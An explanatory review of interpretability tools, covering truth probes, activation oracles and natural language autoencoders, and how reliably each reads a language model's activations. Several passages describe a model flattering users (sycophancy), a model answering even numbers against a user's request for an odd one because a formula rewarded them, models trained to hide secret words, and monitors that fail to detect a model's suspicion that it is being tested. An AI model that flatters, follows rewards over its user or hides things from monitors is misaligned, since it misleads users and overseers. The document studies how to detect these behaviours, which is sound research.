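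Ying and colleagues also added truth directions to the activations of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised it by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The direction shared by all kinds of statement lowered it by 0.07. A direction can therefore be good for detecting truth even if the model doesn't use it to answer.

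These results are compatible with those of Haller and colleagues. Ying and colleagues mostly changed the subject of a statement or the reason for making it, while Haller and colleagues changed its spelling, word order or language. A truth probe may transfer from statements about geography to statements about ethics and still fail when a city's name is misspelled.

Work on how truth directions arise suggests a reason. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random, so working out whether the first was correct helped a model predict the second. In the simplest model, a truth direction appeared because the network compared the attribute it had memorised for a subject with the one in the text. If large models do something similar, a typo in the subject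 could prevent them from recalling the attribute, leaving nothing to compare with the text. That would be a failure of the model, but neither team tested this explanation on misspelled text.

A truth probe may also respond to plausibility. "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" is true but sounds false. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models obvious truths and falsehoods as examples and then asked about surprising ones. During training, the models repeatedly switched between judging what was true and judging what sounded true. Tests of truth probes therefore need surprising statements as well as obvious ones.

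### A model that answers questions about activations

Instead of training a separate probe for each question, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The method has four steps:

1. The researcher gives the target model a prompt and records its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle, which is a fine-tuned copy of the target. The prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation and a question, such as whether a film review is positive.
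3. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each recorded list of activations v to the oracle's own list h at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle writes an answer in the usual way.

The addition in the third step is

h′ = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

so the inserted list always has the same length as the oracle's own. This lets the oracle handle activations from different layers, but it also discards their original length, which in image classifiers can help to reveal an unfamiliar input.

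Activations are themselves an unfamiliar form of input for a language model, so Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples to train one to read them. The examples were questions about the target model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded tokens.

They then tested the oracles on information that was missing from the target's prompt or hidden in it. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, the target received secret instructions in Base64, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

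The researchers also fine-tuned models on invented biographies and gave them only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles may not be entirely at fault, because the activations may not have held the facts in a stable form. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

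Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong. The oracles' training didn't teach them to express uncertainty, so they usually give an answer even when their confidence is low.

### When the oracle is at fault

Sometimes an oracle has the right information but uses the wrong threshold, like the probe with the sketches. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked one whether a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they wanted to hear). Its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No". But the difference between the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with an AUC of 0.83. Someone who looked only at the accuracy might have concluded that the activations contained no sign of sycophancy.

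A correct answer from an oracle can also mislead. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, many apparent successes come from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words around an activation and answers from those. This could hide a misreading. If a model reads "otters" as "others" and writes about other people, an oracle that recovers the original word may still report otters.

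Repeated sampling can remove many invented answers. In a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. They then took ten answers to each question and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Only 19.4% of cases remained, but 94.3% of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 cases, the filter would leave about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 and 534 without it.

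Agreement doesn't help when the oracle makes the same error every time. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that each had their own secret word. An oracle became worse at finding the word of the model it was trained on.

| Activations used to train the oracle | Secret word named exactly | Word or a close associate named |
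|---|---|---|
| From the original model, with no secret word | 94% | 99% |
| From a model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| From a model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models trained only on the word game and willing to give hints. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse.

Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. Other tests traced the failure to the oracles' middle and later layers. One possible reason is that the word was present in all of their training examples, so it never helped to distinguish one answer from another.

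Bersia and Gaintseva's probes of the word-game models identified the secret words almost perfectly, but each model always had the same word, so a probe could succeed just by identifying the model. They point this out themselves, and don't treat the result as proof that a model was representing its word during unrelated conversations.

### Descriptions that can reproduce an activation

An oracle's answer can be influenced by the question. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by producing descriptions without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. A verbaliser turns a list of activations h into a description, and a reconstructor uses only the description to produce an estimate ĥ of the original list. Training reduces the average of

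‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude so that the descriptions would start out readable. The later descriptions were informative but often got details wrong. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned.

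Claims about a text's general theme were more often correct than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking individual claims. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so it is unknown whether claims about the model's reasoning are equally reliable.

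Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does, just as the nickname "Tiny" may identify a very tall man. Two findings cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) support this. In an experiment by Chalnev, descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Blank and colleagues found that nearly every description contained a claim contradicted by the surrounding text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore assesses each claim separately instead of relying on the reconstruction score for the whole description.

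Reconstruction is more useful as a warning, because a sharp drop suggests that the autoencoder is outside its training range. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders to lightly fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained for, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. But good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is correct if a wrong description can still identify the activation.

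Two newer methods are meant to reduce invented claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the verbaliser to convey the whole range of activations that fit a description, not just a single best estimate. This slowed the growth of invented claims during training. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. People can inspect the reconstructed text, and the method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best alternative. This method seems better suited to showing what an activation retains of the input than what the model concluded from it.

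### Inserting a known concept

Researchers rarely know what an activation represents, so they have no correct answer to check a description against. They can create one by inserting a concept themselves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) to study whether models can notice changes to their own activations. Lindsey added a direction representing a concept to a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it. According to Karvonen and colleagues' summary, models can sometimes tell that someone is steering them and describe the concept.

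The claim that a model "sometimes" reports an inserted concept is hard to interpret without both the hit rate (how often it reports a concept that was inserted) and the false-alarm rate (how often it reports one that wasn't). Suppose, hypothetically, that a model reports an inserted concept in 30 of 100 trials. If it also reports one in 30 of 100 trials without an insertion, its reports give no evidence of whether a concept was inserted. If it does so in only 1 of those 100 trials, a report is strong evidence of an insertion, because it is 30 times as likely with one as without. The lack of a report would still be weak evidence that nothing was inserted, since the model misses 70 of 100 insertions.

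Naming the concept isn't conclusive either, because the added direction may simply make the model more likely to write a certain word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem in their interventions. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the autoencoder's description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time. This supports the description, but the change might also have made the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context.

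A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, without naming any number. The resulting change to the activations made odd answers more common than a random change did. The description had evidently captured something that affected the model's choice.

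Researchers can also test the tool by inserting a known concept into the model's activations. The same team did this in six evaluations, using a direction for "this is a test." The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often when the team added the direction and less often when they subtracted it. But the tool missed clear cases in another evaluation, where the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the descriptions mentioned this less often than the model's own text did. One reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's remark failed to mention a test, so a description that omits a concept is weak evidence that the model has overlooked it.
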